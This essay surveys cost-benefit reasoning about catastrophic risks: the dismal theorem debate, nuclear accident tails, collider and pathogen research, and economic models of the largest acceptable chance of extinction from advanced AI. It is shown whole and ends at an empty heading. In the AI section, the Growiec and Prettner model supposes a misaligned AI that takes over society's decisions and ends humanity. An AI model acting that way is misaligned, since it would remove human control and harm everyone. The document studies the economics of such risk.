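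Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic records from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. A smaller tail exponent means a fatter tail, and he found an exponent of about 4.2 for falls in output of more than about 15% over a decade. He calculated that even with an exponent of 3, risk aversion (γ) would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which is higher than researchers normally observe.

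His evidence is weaker for the most extreme cases. For falls of more than 70%, he estimated an exponent of 2.4, with a wide margin of error. By his formula, the theorem would then apply at a γ of about 3.4, within the range that Pindyck gives. The observations at the very end of the tail all came from Liberia. The record also contains only national disasters, in which the rest of the world could still trade and send aid, so it is a poor guide to a loss that falls on everyone at once.

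Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this critique, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009). In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he agreed that changing the utility function or cutting off the tail easily removes the infinity. But the result is still a very large number whose size depends on exactly how the analyst removed it. A limit on temperature would not solve the problem either, because nobody knows how much harm extreme temperatures would do. For example, two common types of damage formula can both imply a 3% loss of consumption at 3°C of warming, but losses of 58% and 74% at 20°C. Weitzman also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate models.

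Pindyck accepts that the tail may be fat but rejects unlimited marginal utility. In his model, T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. He compared a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution, each with about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C, and assumed that marginal utility stops rising once the loss of consumption reaches some maximum. The table shows the expected value of an extra unit of consumption as a multiple of its value without warming, calculated from his formulas with a γ of 2.

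| Loss of consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 95% | 13.0 | 20.1 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With the limit at 90%, the thin tail gives the higher value because it makes moderately bad outcomes more likely. Pindyck concluded that whether a tail is fat or thin does not by itself determine how much to spend on prevention. He also thought elaborate modelling was sometimes unnecessary. In his view, if a near-existential threat is "not totally improbable" and people can reduce it, they should.

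The table also supports Weitzman. With a thin tail, the choice of limit hardly matters, but with a fat tail, raising the limit from 90% to 99% multiplies the answer by five. It is hard to see what evidence could decide between those limits.

Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, raise a different objection, that Weitzman's infinite price applies to the first tiny unit of consumption people transfer to the future and falls as they transfer more. Suppose people could set aside 1% of today's consumption that was certain to survive any disaster. Future consumption could then never fall below 1% of today's level, and at a γ of 2 an extra unit could never be worth more than 10,000 times what it is worth today. Horowitz and Lange show that where Weitzman's price applies, the best amount to spend on protection is finite.

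This is correct, but it assumes that some transfers are certain to arrive. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, responds to an earlier version of the argument by pointing out that cutting emissions only changes the odds of a catastrophe. He replaces the sure transfer with spending that makes the tail thinner. Let the probability density of extreme warming fall as T^−g, and let consumption fall as T^−d. Expected wellbeing is then finite only if

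g > 1 + d(γ − 1)

If g and d are both 2, the values Millner takes from published climate models, γ has to be below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damage estimate, where d is about 6.7, γ has to be below 1.15. If spending cannot thin the tail enough to meet the condition, the infinity returns for the whole decision, not just the first unit. Deployment is closer to Millner's case than to Horowitz and Lange's, since refusing a technology changes the odds of disaster without guaranteeing anyone a minimum income.

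The only type of criticism Millner finds convincing is the rejection of the standard utility function. Other functions give finite answers even with fat tails, and some make the answer fairly insensitive to the tail. But choosing one means deciding how bad the end of a society would be, which is partly an ethical question. Surveys of what people would pay to avoid a disaster may not answer it. Millner shows that a social measure built from individual preferences can be infinitely negative even when each person's utility has a limit, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total. The standard models also treat a catastrophe as a fall in average consumption and don't explicitly account for how many people survive.

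The critics have a good case against the infinity, since a utility function that works for ordinary changes in income need not hold near extinction. Their objections do much less to reduce the dependence on assumptions about the worst outcomes. An analyst can still reach a firm conclusion if a technology adds to the risk of catastrophe and fails the test with a floor of 1% of consumption, because it will also fail with any lower floor. If it passes at 1% but fails at 0.1%, the result depends on the floor chosen, and the decision may have to rest on a rule that does not need exact probabilities.

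### Fat tails in the nuclear record

Some evidence on whether real technologies produce fat-tailed losses comes from nuclear power. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, studied 99 incidents and accidents at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009, each of which killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. They found that the probability of a loss of at least S followed a power law,

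Pr(loss ≥ S) = C / S^μ

where C is a constant and the exponent μ was about 0.7, give or take 0.1.

If the exponent is 1 or less, the theoretical average loss is infinite. At 0.7, accidents at least ten times as costly are only about five times as rare (10^0.7 ≈ 5), so each tenfold increase in cost adds about twice as much to the average as the one before, and the total grows without limit. At 1.5, accidents at least ten times as costly would be about 32 times as rare, and each tenfold increase would add only about a third as much as the one before.

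Sornette and colleagues compared this record with probabilistic safety assessments, in which engineers trace the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each chain is. The assessments had a much thinner tail and underestimated the frequency of events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about a hundred, even leaving aside possible mistakes in the analysis.

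A simple model of cascading failures could explain this. At each stage, an accident has a probability b of going further, and each further stage does a times as much damage as the last. The tail exponent is then |ln b| / ln a. Fitting the model to the safety assessments gives b = 0.90 and a = 1.05, so the exponent is about 2.2 and the average is finite. Fitting it to the accident record gives b = 0.95 and a = 1.10, so the exponent is about 0.5, somewhat lower than the direct estimate, and the average is infinite. An error of about 5% in each input can therefore turn an infinite average into a finite one.

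After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the number of incidents per year fell by roughly 70%, but Sornette and colleagues found no significant change in the relative frequency of large and small losses. Safety measures seem to have prevented many accidents from starting without making those that did start less likely to grow. In the formula for the value of deployment, this would raise π but leave D unchanged.

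The sample is small, and its average is finite. But if the true exponent is 0.7, that average will tend to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for every tenfold increase in the number of events, because a longer record is likely to contain a larger disaster. Nobody can tell from 99 events whether the power law continues beyond the largest of them. Sornette and colleagues also warned that the database, which its compiler assembled partly from press reports, was not reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

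The average loss cannot be infinite, because a reactor contains a limited amount of radioactive material and no accident can destroy more than everything people own. But the average still depends on the largest possible loss. If the power law holds for losses above $30 million, the range in which the estimates of the exponent were stable, a limit of $1 trillion gives an average of about $2.2 billion. A limit of $100 trillion gives about $9 billion, although hardly any of the accidents in a record of this size would differ between the two cases.

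These results are compatible with Nordhaus's much higher exponents, because he measured falls in a whole country's output, and even a billion-dollar accident is tiny on that scale. The nuclear record is good evidence that losses from a complex technology can have a fatter tail than its engineers expect, but it does not show that a society's total consumption has a tail fat enough for the dismal theorem to apply.

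### Several catastrophes at once

The calculations so far have considered one catastrophe at a time. Pindyck points out that this cannot work when there are several. If people would pay 10% of national income to avert each of twelve catastrophes, considered separately, the total would be 120% of national income. They cannot pay that much, so what they would pay to avert each catastrophe on its own is not what they should pay when they face all twelve.

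In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that averting every catastrophe may be a mistake, even if averting each one on its own is worth more than it costs. In their model, the value of averting one catastrophe depends on which others society averts.

Suppose there are two catastrophes and γ is 2. People would give up 60% of their consumption to avert the first alone, or 20% to avert the second alone, while the actual costs are 20% and 10%. Both projects pass when an analyst considers them separately. For each catastrophe, let w be the share people would give up and let B = w / (1 − w), which is 1.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Once society has averted the first, the B for the second falls to

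0.25 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.1

which corresponds to a w of only 9.1%. That is less than the 10% cost, so society should avert the first catastrophe and live with the risk of the second. Future people will be richer on average without the first catastrophe, and a further loss would therefore hurt them less.

The same reasoning applies to a technology that creates a new danger. In this example, avoiding the second catastrophe is worth 20% of consumption in a world that also faces the first, but only 9.1% in a world that does not. A new risk therefore does more harm in a world that is already dangerous. If a regulator judges two hazardous technologies separately, each against a baseline without the other, the sum of the two results will understate the harm of approving both.

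## What has the test said about particle colliders, pathogen research and science as a whole?

Published calculations of this kind often concern research, because a discovery can put everyone at risk before anyone sells a product. Richard Posner's estimate for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider is negative. A detailed estimate for science as a whole is positive unless research adds enough to the risk of human extinction. For experiments that make viruses more transmissible, the best-known figures cover expected deaths but not benefits. All these results depend heavily on the probability of events that have never happened.

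### Pricing the end of the world

The collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might create a strangelet, a clump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract nearby nuclei, turn them into more strange matter and keep growing until it had reduced the Earth to a sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this almost impossible for theoretical reasons.

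Two groups of physicists also used astronomical evidence to set upper limits on the risk. One was a panel of four appointed by Brookhaven's director, according to Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC*. The other worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Posner's figure of 1 in 10 million a year lay between their limits.

*The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of Posner's book, explains Posner's other figures. Posner put the benefits at $250 million a year and the cost of extinction, before discounting, at $600 trillion. The second figure counts six billion deaths, doubled to allow for people who would never be born, at $50,000 each. Posner reached this very low value per life by taking the usual value of a statistical life, a few million dollars, and cutting it a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such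 small risks. Parson found none of Posner's reasons persuasive and estimated that a conventional value would multiply the cost of extinction by 40 to 100.

The table recalculates the collider's NPV over ten years for other probabilities, at Posner's price and at 40 times that price.

| Chance of catastrophe per year | Origin of the figure | NPV at Posner's price | NPV at 40 times that price |
|---|---|---|---|
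| 1 in 1 million | Brookhaven panel's most cautious limit | −$4.7 billion | −$204 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | Posner's choice | −$100 million | −$20 billion |
| 1 in 500 million | CERN group's main limit | +$390 million | About zero |
| 1 in 500 billion | Brookhaven panel's least cautious limit | +$400 million | +$400 million |

At Posner's price, the collider breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 12.5 million a year, only a fifth lower than the risk he assumed.

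His figure was also an upper limit on the risk rather than an estimate of it. A larger risk would be hard to reconcile with what astronomers observe, but the true risk could be zero. If a project passes the test even at the upper limit, the limit is enough to clear it. If it fails there, the project may still be a good one, and the evidence is too weak to tell.

### Has nature already run the experiment?

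The physicists' main reply was that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, many of them with far more energy than an accelerator can supply. Hemel, in *The End of the World As We Know It?*, put Posner's figures to physicists at Harvard. One of them gave this argument, and others said the risk was zero, or so close to it that weighing it against the benefits was pointless.

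Posner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a cosmic ray hitting the Moon tends to scatter the nuclei it strikes, which makes them less likely to clump together than nuclei in the collider, where the beams meet head-on.

The CERN group avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets made there would slow down, drift into newly forming stars and make them explode, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. The group's main upper limit on the risk was 2 in a billion for each year the collider ran.

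Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, argued in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that these limits were not reassuring enough on their own. With six billion people alive, the CERN group's main limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths over ten years, and the Brookhaven panel's most cautious one allowed 60,000. Kent thought no government would approve a collider certain to kill 120 people. Yet the Brookhaven panel's first draft said a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

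The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. The panel's limits correspond to an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. At that rate, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. The limits would have to be three times as high to exclude greater risks with 95% confidence.

Kent then worked out what limit would match existing safety rules. British guidance on nuclear waste set a target of keeping the yearly risk below one in a million for accidents that might kill about five people. Killing everyone would be roughly a billion times worse, so the limit should be a billion times lower, or 1 in 10^15 a year. If humanity could otherwise last another billion years, counting those future lives would lower the limit to 1 in 10^22.

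People involved in policy at both laboratories had discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test". Under this test, an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent objected that natural dangers do not normally excuse avoidable ones. Few people would forgive an industry for killing 10,000 bystanders a year just because many more people die of natural causes.

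Kent's limit of 1 in 10^15 is about 80 million times stricter than the break-even risk in Posner's calculation, partly because Kent did not count the collider's benefits. He accepted that a cost-benefit analysis might justify a looser limit. A laboratory that relied on such an analysis would have to argue that the benefits were worth the risk, but the laboratories had called the risk negligible.

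### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated risk of 2 in a billion assumes that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for the possibility that it is not. Let X be the catastrophe, A the event that the safety argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it is not. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

A safety report can give only the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

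One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would end in retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat.
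- **Model:** the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected at most 8 megatons and got 15.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

The CERN group's argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the group calculated.

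In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would be poor evidence of safety even if most planets perished. Their corrected estimate put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so in this case correcting the argument did not reveal a danger.

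In Posner's calculation, the break-even risk of disaster is about 8 in 10 million over the collider's ten years. If the safety argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, then by the formula the collider passes the test only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below about 1 in 1,250. With the higher values of life, that chance would have to be below 1 in 50,000 or even 1 in 125,000.

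The method's main weakness is that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Something can be safe even if the proof of its safety is wrong. In the one-in-a-billion example, if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were one in a million, the total would be only 2 in a billion. The correction can therefore be a factor of two or a thousand, depending on a number for which there is almost no evidence.

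Some critics thought the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues replied that dropping a pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. Colliders are different because physicists had described specific mechanisms by which one could cause a disaster.

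The best remedy is several independent arguments. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano provided these in 2008 for the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine at CERN that some people feared would create black holes. They argued that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If not, the black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth if they were dangerous. If that was also wrong, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. A shared mistake about the physics would make that figure too low.

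Ord and colleagues still thought CERN needed further analysis. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the whole safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, then the chance of disaster if it was unsound would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low.

CERN's physicists did not publish a probability for a black-hole disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a figure below 1 in 10^40 in a talk. The chance that such an estimate is wrong must be far larger than the probability it gives for a disaster.

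### Viruses that spread more easily

Estimates for pathogen research can draw on some accident data, because laboratory workers sometimes catch the germs they study, whereas nobody has ever seen a strangelet. In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk from experiments that create new, highly transmissible strains of influenza. US records suggested that a high-security laboratory had about a 0.2% chance each year of infecting a worker. They put the chance that such an infection would spread around the world at between 5% and 60%. Together, these figures imply a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% that a year's work in one laboratory would start a pandemic. Allowing for how deadly the virus might be, they estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

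Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, objected to the accident rate because the records covered laboratories that handled other pathogens with different precautions. His staff had extra protective equipment, vaccines and antiviral drugs. He calculated that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, which is millions of times less often than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply.

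Fouchier was right that a general accident rate may not fit a particular laboratory. But his own figure is so small that the chance that his argument is flawed matters much more. If there is one chance in a thousand that he is wrong and Lipsitch and Inglesby are right, the expected toll is still between 2 and 1,400 deaths per laboratory-year.

The US government commissioned a fuller assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which reported in 2016. Data on human error in laboratories were so poor that Gryphon mostly estimated relative risks, comparing modified pathogens with natural ones, and it described most of the benefits in words. These results can help a regulator decide which experiments need the most care, but they cannot show whether an experiment has a positive NPV, because that requires an absolute probability and a value for the benefits.

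### A year of science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the value of both the benefits and the dangers of science. He asked whether speeding up science is good if new knowledge will eventually let small groups engineer deadly viruses. He called the period after that point the "time of perils". His baseline is a world that pauses science for one year, which delays both the benefits and the perils.

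A simplified version of his model shows how the comparison works. Suppose a parent can pause science for a year, and that the perils will otherwise begin when their child is born. Without the pause, the family faces one more year of peril, with an extra probability d of death. A death in that year would cost two lifetimes of wellbeing, the child's and that of the grandchild who would never be born. The benefits of science arrive slowly, so only the grandchild gets them. They raise the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by a fraction x through higher income and y through better health. Science is worth continuing if

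2d < x + y

Clancy put x at 0.125% and y at 0.261%, so the break-even value of d is about 0.2% a year.

In the full model, which covers the whole world, the benefits of science take 74 years to reach the average person, while the perils begin in about 15. The model also includes a 2% chance each year that an upheaval such as transformative AI makes past trends useless as a guide, which works like a discount rate. In the version that treats health more realistically, science breaks even when the perils add about 0.13 percentage points to everyone's annual risk of death, which is roughly the excess death toll of the Covid pandemic in 2021, repeated every year.

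Clancy estimated the actual risk using a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, which included specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with good records on short-term questions. After long discussions, the median superforecaster put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100 at 4%, and the median specialist put it at about 10%. Clancy converted these and other answers into yearly risks. The table shows the results from the version of the model with realistic health. Returns on science are relative to giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

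| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly risk of death in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on science, leaving out extinction | 68 times | 48 times |
| Extra yearly risk of extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | About 19,000 years | About 95 years |

If extinction is excluded, science passes the test because the break-even risk is more than 60 times the superforecasters' estimate and more than three times the experts'.

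Extinction can make the net value of science negative because it would also destroy whatever comes after the present era. The last row of the table gives the value of that future in years of today's total human wellbeing. The expected loss from an extra year of peril is roughly the yearly risk of extinction times that value. On Clancy's figures, the other effects of a year of science are worth 8 to 11 days of present world wellbeing. At a yearly risk of 1 in 4,375, the expected loss is therefore larger than the benefit if the future is worth more than about 95 years.

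The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of more than 140, so the answer depends largely on which group's estimate is used. Clancy preferred the superforecasters' lower estimates. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risks. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests general pessimism. In an earlier exercise, experts' central estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks by certain groups between 2013 and 2022, but apparently only one took place. It is reasonable to lean towards the lower estimates for these reasons, but not to ignore the higher ones, because only 14 biosecurity experts took part and forecasts of extinction have no track record.

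The choice of baseline can also change whether the net value is positive or negative. If scientists have already published the dangerous knowledge, a pause no longer delays the perils, and more science is always beneficial in the model. Faster science could also end the perils sooner by producing better defences. Clancy gave each possibility about even odds and put the chance that the experts were right at one in four. Together, these estimates left a chance of about 6% that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction.

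Clancy declined to turn that 6% into an expected value, because he distrusted models so far from historical experience. On a rough calculation from his figures, if faster science has a 6% chance of adding the experts' extinction risk and otherwise has no effect on extinction, it fails the test once the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present wellbeing. Many people would value the future more than that. The threshold would be higher if faster science sometimes prevents extinction, as he thought it might.

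Clancy's results also depend on how soon AI transforms the world. He assumes a 2% chance of this each year, which gives present trends a 22% chance of lasting the 74 years until the benefits arrive. With a 5% yearly chance, that falls to about 2%, while the chance of present trends lasting until the perils begin falls only from 74% to 46%. The break-even risk is therefore well below 0.13% for anyone who expects such a change soon.

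### Did anyone in charge use the numbers?

Posner published his calculation in 2004, four years after the collider started. Kent understood that the US government had approved the collider partly because of the Brookhaven panel's first report. After he criticised that report, the panel removed its reassuring descriptions of the limits and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, but it still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again based on the revised case.

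The clearest example of an official with a numerical threshold comes from the American atomic bomb project. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, reportedly said he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of destroying life on Earth had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent found no such calculation. The surviving analysis gives reasons why it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the figure up.

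For pathogen research, US officials have relied on pauses and case-by-case review. The government paused funding for some experiments in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017 under a new framework. The framework required reviewers to judge whether the benefits justified the risks, but set no maximum probability or number of expected deaths. In May 2025, a presidential order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The order defined such research by the harm it could do, also without a numerical threshold.

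Clancy advised science funders to keep the two aims mostly separate, by speeding up research in general while paying for measures against catastrophic risks. This avoids the need to settle the extinction estimate, but it works only if funders can reduce the risks without slowing the science. He made an exception for fields where the danger is unusually clear, such as gain-of-function research.

Parson doubted that people would ever use numbers as flexible as Posner's to decide whether to build a collider. He expected the choice to depend on how they weigh caution against the pursuit of knowledge, with the figures perhaps added afterwards to justify it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on AI risk, defends using rough and disputed probabilities on the grounds that doing nothing is also a choice and decision-makers often have no better estimates. Kent's proposal would make it harder to fit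 the numbers to a decision already made. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits to risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and to include experts with no stake in the experiment when judging whether it meets those limits.

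## What has the test said about advanced AI?

Published calculations of the largest acceptable chance of extinction from advanced AI range from about 0.001% to 97%. The differences come mostly from how the calculations value wealth and survival, whether they count people not yet born, and what they assume would happen if nobody built the technology, rather than from disagreement about how dangerous AI is. In all of them, a single planner with no rivals decides for everyone.

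### When should a planner stop?

The best-known calculation comes from a Stanford economist, Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*. His planner can run a powerful AI for as long as they like. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year brings a chance h of human extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−hT). To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and consumption then stays level for ever. Expected wellbeing is proportional to

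e^(−hT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where u(c) is the yearly wellbeing that people get from consumption c, and being dead counts as zero.

Running the AI for one more year costs h × u(c), the chance of extinction times what people would lose. It adds g × c × u′(c), the extra consumption times the value of an extra unit. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / h

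The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones put it at about 6 in the United States today, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The right-hand side is the growth gained for each unit of risk. With his purely illustrative figures of 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk from AI, the planner should continue until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption.

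How long that takes depends on risk aversion (γ).

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In the logarithmic case, the value of a year of life rises by one each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7. Raising that value from 6 to 10 therefore requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to achieve this.

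At 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk, the ratio g/h is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never switch the AI on. At this growth rate, starting makes sense only if the yearly risk is no more than about 1.7%. This limit is the same for every γ because Jones fits each version of the model to the same value of life today, so in this model risk aversion affects only how long to keep the AI running.

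### Why great wealth justifies so little risk

With a γ of 2, people in the model gain less from extra consumption as they get richer, and they lose more by dying. Yearly wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so it is 6 now and unlimited consumption would raise it only to 7. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%.

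The upper limit matters most if AI leads to a singularity, which here means that consumption becomes infinite. Jones examined this case in a second model, where deploying the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction and consumption would grow by 2% a year without it. If consumption would not grow without AI, exchanging a sure 6 for a chance of 7 would justify a risk of up to one in seven. But with later years discounted, 2% growth would provide half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is only 7.1%.

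When γ is 1 or less, wellbeing has no upper limit, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones found this unappealing. Such values of γ are also below the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck reported.

The same formula implies that rich and poor people should disagree about AI. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half the average amount values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption. They would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in exchange for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%.

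### Longer lives

Advanced AI might also cure diseases. The second model includes a case in which it cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the largest acceptable risk of extinction.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
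| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Longer lives make so much difference because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, do not have diminishing returns. The planner discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the death rate, so a life is worth 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years without AI and 1/0.015, or about 67, with it. The planner would therefore accept a risk of up to 25% for the longer life, even if nobody became richer.

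Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because the planner is risking an ever more valuable future. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of Jones's examples, partly because a lower death rate with an unchanged birth rate makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling the length of life doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing without discounting would accept a risk of up to 50%.

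These results assume that the whole gain in life expectancy is due to AI. If ordinary medical research would eventually achieve the same gain, deploying AI only brings it forward, and the acceptable risk is lower. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones accepted that many people see a difference between the two, and that taking this difference into account could lead to more cautious answers.

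### The value of life

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached much stricter limits. They considered AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and then takes over society's main decisions. They assumed that if this AI is misaligned (its goals conflict with human flourishing), humanity dies out at once. In their main case, growth is 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it, the planner discounts future wellbeing at 3%, and γ is 1.5. Under these assumptions, the AI is worth building only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

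The difference comes from the value of life, not from risk aversion, since a γ of 1.5 is lower than the 2 that gave Jones 4.9%. Growiec and Prettner measure wellbeing from the level of consumption at which people can barely survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much, as if someone who now spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. People so far above the minimum already have nearly all the wellbeing that the formula allows, so they have almost nothing to gain from growth.

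The table shows the value of a year of life implied by their assumptions. The last column gives their limit recalculated with Jones's value of 6.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Largest acceptable risk | Largest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0012% | 8% |

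Hardly anyone behaves as if a year of life were worth 430 years of consumption, so the 0.28% limit is stricter than ordinary preferences imply. But a value of 6 years may be too low for extinction, because it is based on small risks that people face as individuals. Growiec and Prettner point out that humanity may reasonably fear a shared risk of extinction more than individuals fear their own deaths, since when one person dies, others normally survive to continue the species.

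They also asked what a planner should do if AI were certain to cause extinction eventually. In their main case, building it is still worthwhile if extinction comes at least 196 years later. With a year of life worth 6, the minimum is about 63 years. These answers depend heavily on the discount rate. At 3%, everything after year 196 has only about 0.3% of the total weight.

### What happens without AI?

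In Jones's first model, consumption stands still whenever the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, allowed it to grow by 2% a year instead, and spread the danger over the time that the AI runs. If wellbeing is logarithmic, the planner should now stop when the value of a year of life reaches

(g − g₀)/h − g₀/ρ

where g₀ is growth without AI and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts future wellbeing. The first term counts only the growth that AI adds. The second lowers the stopping point because survivors will go on getting richer anyway, which makes survival worth more.

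With 10% growth, a 1% yearly risk and a discount rate of 4%, the stopping point falls from 10 to 7.5, and the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 40. At a discount rate of 1%, the stopping point falls to 6 and the planner never starts. Houlden's own results, for a γ slightly above 1, include a fall in running time from 37 years to 15 and a case in which the AI stays off.

A world without advanced AI may not be safe either. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on the level of technology. If technology stopped at a level where that risk was 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving another thousand years, and its chance of surviving longer would keep shrinking towards zero. Developing technology further is the only way to reach a safer level. Passing through a dangerous stage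 in 50 years instead of 100 roughly halves the risk from that stage.

Wealth may help too, because richer people are willing to give up more for safety. If this effect is strong enough, the yearly risk first rises and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In the latest version of their paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth brings more consumption and less risk.

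This is a good argument against assuming that stagnation is safe, but a weaker one for hurrying AI, because it concerns a general acceleration in which protective technologies arrive sooner along with dangerous ones. One of the paper's examples shows that if technology speeds up but safety measures don't improve any faster, acceleration can make catastrophe certain where survival had been possible.

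The argument also depends on where the risk comes from. If the danger lies in the act of developing a technology, like one round of Russian roulette, developing it sooner does not make it safer, and never developing it avoids the risk. Jones's second model treats AI this way.

### When is it safe enough to deploy?

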